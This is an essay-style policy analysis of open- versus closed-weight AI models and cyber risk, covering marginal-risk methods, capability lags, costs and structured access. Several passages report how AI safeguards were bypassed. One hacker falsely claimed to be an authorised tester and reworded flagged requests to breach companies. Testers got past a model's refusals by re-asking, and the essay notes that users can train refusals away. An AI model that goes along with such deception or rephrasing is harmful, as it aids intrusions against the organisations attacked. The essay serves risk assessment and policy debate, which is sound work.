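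Some evidence supports the claim about defenders. Uren describes a young hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was doing an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued. Safeguards like these can inconvenience honest users and still fail to stop someone who lies. A list of vetted partners would have kept him out, though, so his case counts against relying on safeguards more than against restriction in general.

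Defenders may also get less from the same model than attackers do. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, made a similar point in September. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a server loses only an afternoon, but a hospital that runs an agent on its own network may lose its patient records. Hugging Face, which has many AI engineers, could use GLM-5.2 at once, but most hospitals could not. Open models do benefit hospitals that want AI, because they can run one without sending patients' data to anyone else.

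Goldwasser's argument about cryptography relied on discoveries spreading, and Uren similarly calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Yet in the same newsletter he defends police operations against criminal networks, which he compares to mowing a lawn. In May 2024, police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that delivers malware, but it was back by October. If five months of disruption was worth the effort, keeping a model from criminals for five months could be too. Uren could fairly reply that police takedowns hurt only criminals, while holding back a model also deprives defenders of it.

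Open weights protect users from sudden decisions by others. When the June directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, people running an open model on their own machines would have been unaffected. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about everyone depending on the same few models. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that put huge numbers of computers at risk because their chips had similar designs. A closed developer alone decides what its model will refuse to do, which adds to the concentration of power that Hadshar and Davidson fear.

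Still, someone has to pay to train open models. Llama 2 took about $6 million of computing at 2024 rental prices, and a frontier model now costs far more. The strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which could stop publishing weights at any time. Users would keep the models they had, but within a year those models would be well behind the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing companies.

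### Measuring marginal risk

A biologist can get the same fact about a virus from an open model or from an encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia is just as convenient, the marginal risk of the model is close to zero. Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps:

1. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens without open models.
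3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step needs a baseline, which could be older tools or closed models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, mentions both.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they didn't show that open models had increased the risk. In their own trial analyses, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. The risk from automated searches for software flaws looked low because, as of February 2024, they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for this.

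The NCSC provided newer evidence in a post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes the threat from "agentic offensive frameworks". This software, originally designed for authorised mock attacks, lets an AI model carry out much of an intrusion by itself. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

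Much of this harm could happen without open models. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new, and the hacker in Addis Ababa used closed models. Standard security practice would also prevent nearly everything the agency has seen, and the frameworks are easy to detect because they generate so much conspicuous network activity.

The evidence of added risk depends on the baseline. The agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it links to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models hosted on somebody else's servers. The added risk is clear when the baseline is a world without AI agents, since the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little. It is hard to judge against a world with only closed models, because the published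 findings don't show how many attackers used each kind. Without open models, some attackers would have turned to the resellers. But a closed developer can shut down a resold account once it finds it, while nobody can shut down a copy of GLM-5.2.

Defenders can adapt to most of this by making overdue fixes, but some attacks leave them little time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, on the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so anyone can see a security fix before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Even users who install every update promptly would be exposed until it arrives. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the danger by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it.

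Much remains uncertain. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter, and it can't count attacks that nobody notices. Three weeks earlier, officials said that vendors were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two accounts are consistent if attackers are mostly using old weaknesses.

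My reading of these findings would be too strong if it blamed open models for the whole rise.

Open models probably added some risk in the autumn of 2026, mostly for organisations that neglect basic security. A stronger open model could change that assessment.

The method also has gaps, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Comparing each release only with the previous one can also mislead. If each new open model causes 5% more successful attacks than the one before, every release looks minor on its own, but after ten releases there are 63% more attacks. The tenth release should therefore also be compared with a fixed starting point.

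### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that regrets publishing a model can remove the file from its own site and ask other sites to do the same. But it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, and they can share those directly with each other, as happened with LLaMA. The developer also can't monitor copies running on other people's computers. Users can train away the model's refusals, though they may not need to. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

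Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. A licence helps only against people who fear being sued, so this requirement will not stop a ransomware crew.

A model's size gives some temporary control over who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory requires 18 H100 chips. Most people would have to rent these chips or use a hosting service, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialised hosts know which models their customers run. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. By then, people may be able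 to run a comparable model on their own hardware, without a host that knows they are using it.

The danger from a given release is greatest in the first months and declines as defenders fix the flaws that the model can find. Open weights cannot be recalled once released, which also makes them valuable to people who fear losing access. Any mechanism that could recall a model from a criminal could recall it from a hospital too.

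### How far open models trail, and what they cost

Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

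Both figures may be too low. Closed developers don't release all their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on the private ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
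| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Open models can trail closed ones by more in the most dangerous skills than they do on average. In July, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It made more progress than GLM-5.2 but never ran its own code on the target, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for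 the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

A success rate of one in ten is less reassuring when attempts are easy to repeat. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, the simulation had no defenders, and on a real network they might notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

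Prices for the same ability have fallen quickly, though unevenly. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models could solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well overall, cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 was only 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, which is four months older. These are advertised prices, so they partly reflect how much profit each company wants.

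Restricting a closed model therefore keeps its abilities scarce for roughly half a year, and perhaps up to ten months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of six to ten months would put an open model of similar strength between October 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. On that view, a restriction's value depends on how many flaws defenders fix before open models catch up, and Glasswing's public ledger recorded few fixes in its first seven months.

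Restriction may affect how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" from Anthropic, which means training a model on another model's answers. If open developers rely on this, losing access to the best closed models would slow them down. But to hold a capability back for several years, governments would also have to stop developers from publishing weights. If only the United States did so, researchers and criminals there could still download Chinese models.

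### Between open and closed

Under structured access, a scientist might send the developer a program that records which parts of a model respond to questions about viruses. She would receive the recording but not the model's weights. The developer could also promise to keep retired models available so that others can repeat her experiment. But it would still choose who gets access and see what she was investigating. An independent panel could choose the researchers instead, which would matter most to those who have criticised the developer.

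Other researchers need protection more than special access. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors, including Kapoor, proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour for people who test AI models in good faith. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for reporting what they find. Under the technical one, it would promise not to close their accounts for such testing, and an independent body might decide who qualifies and hear appeals. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

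A safe harbour would help a university group whose account a developer closes halfway through its work. It would also attract impostors like the hacker in Addis Ababa, who claimed to be a legitimate tester. Identity checks and mandatory reporting of findings would exclude many impostors, but also some honest researchers who have reasons to stay anonymous.

Developers can also delay the release of weights. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and watched for misuse. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of its best model from the year before. If equally capable open models already exist by then, the release adds little risk, and researchers get to examine a model that many people have used. But if every developer waited for others to release equally capable models first, nobody would release any. A developer could instead wait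 until defenders have had the model for a set time, or until they have fixed most of the flaws they found with it.

Some models may be safe to publish early because they never learned the dangerous material. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and AISI removed texts relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. This method is promising for biology but would be hard to apply to hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned most of what it needs to attack software.

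A developer can publish its methods and keep its weights private. A criminal with only a laptop can't use a paper on training, but a rival company or government with thousands of chips can use it to catch up. Someone who mainly fears misuse should therefore prefer publishing methods to publishing weights, while someone who mainly fears a race between developers has reason to worry about the methods too. That is why MIRI's draft would ban publishing many of them. There is a better case for sharing safety tests than training methods, because the tests let outsiders check a company's claims and do little to help its competitors build a stronger model. The exact questions may have to stay private so that other developers can't train their models to pass.
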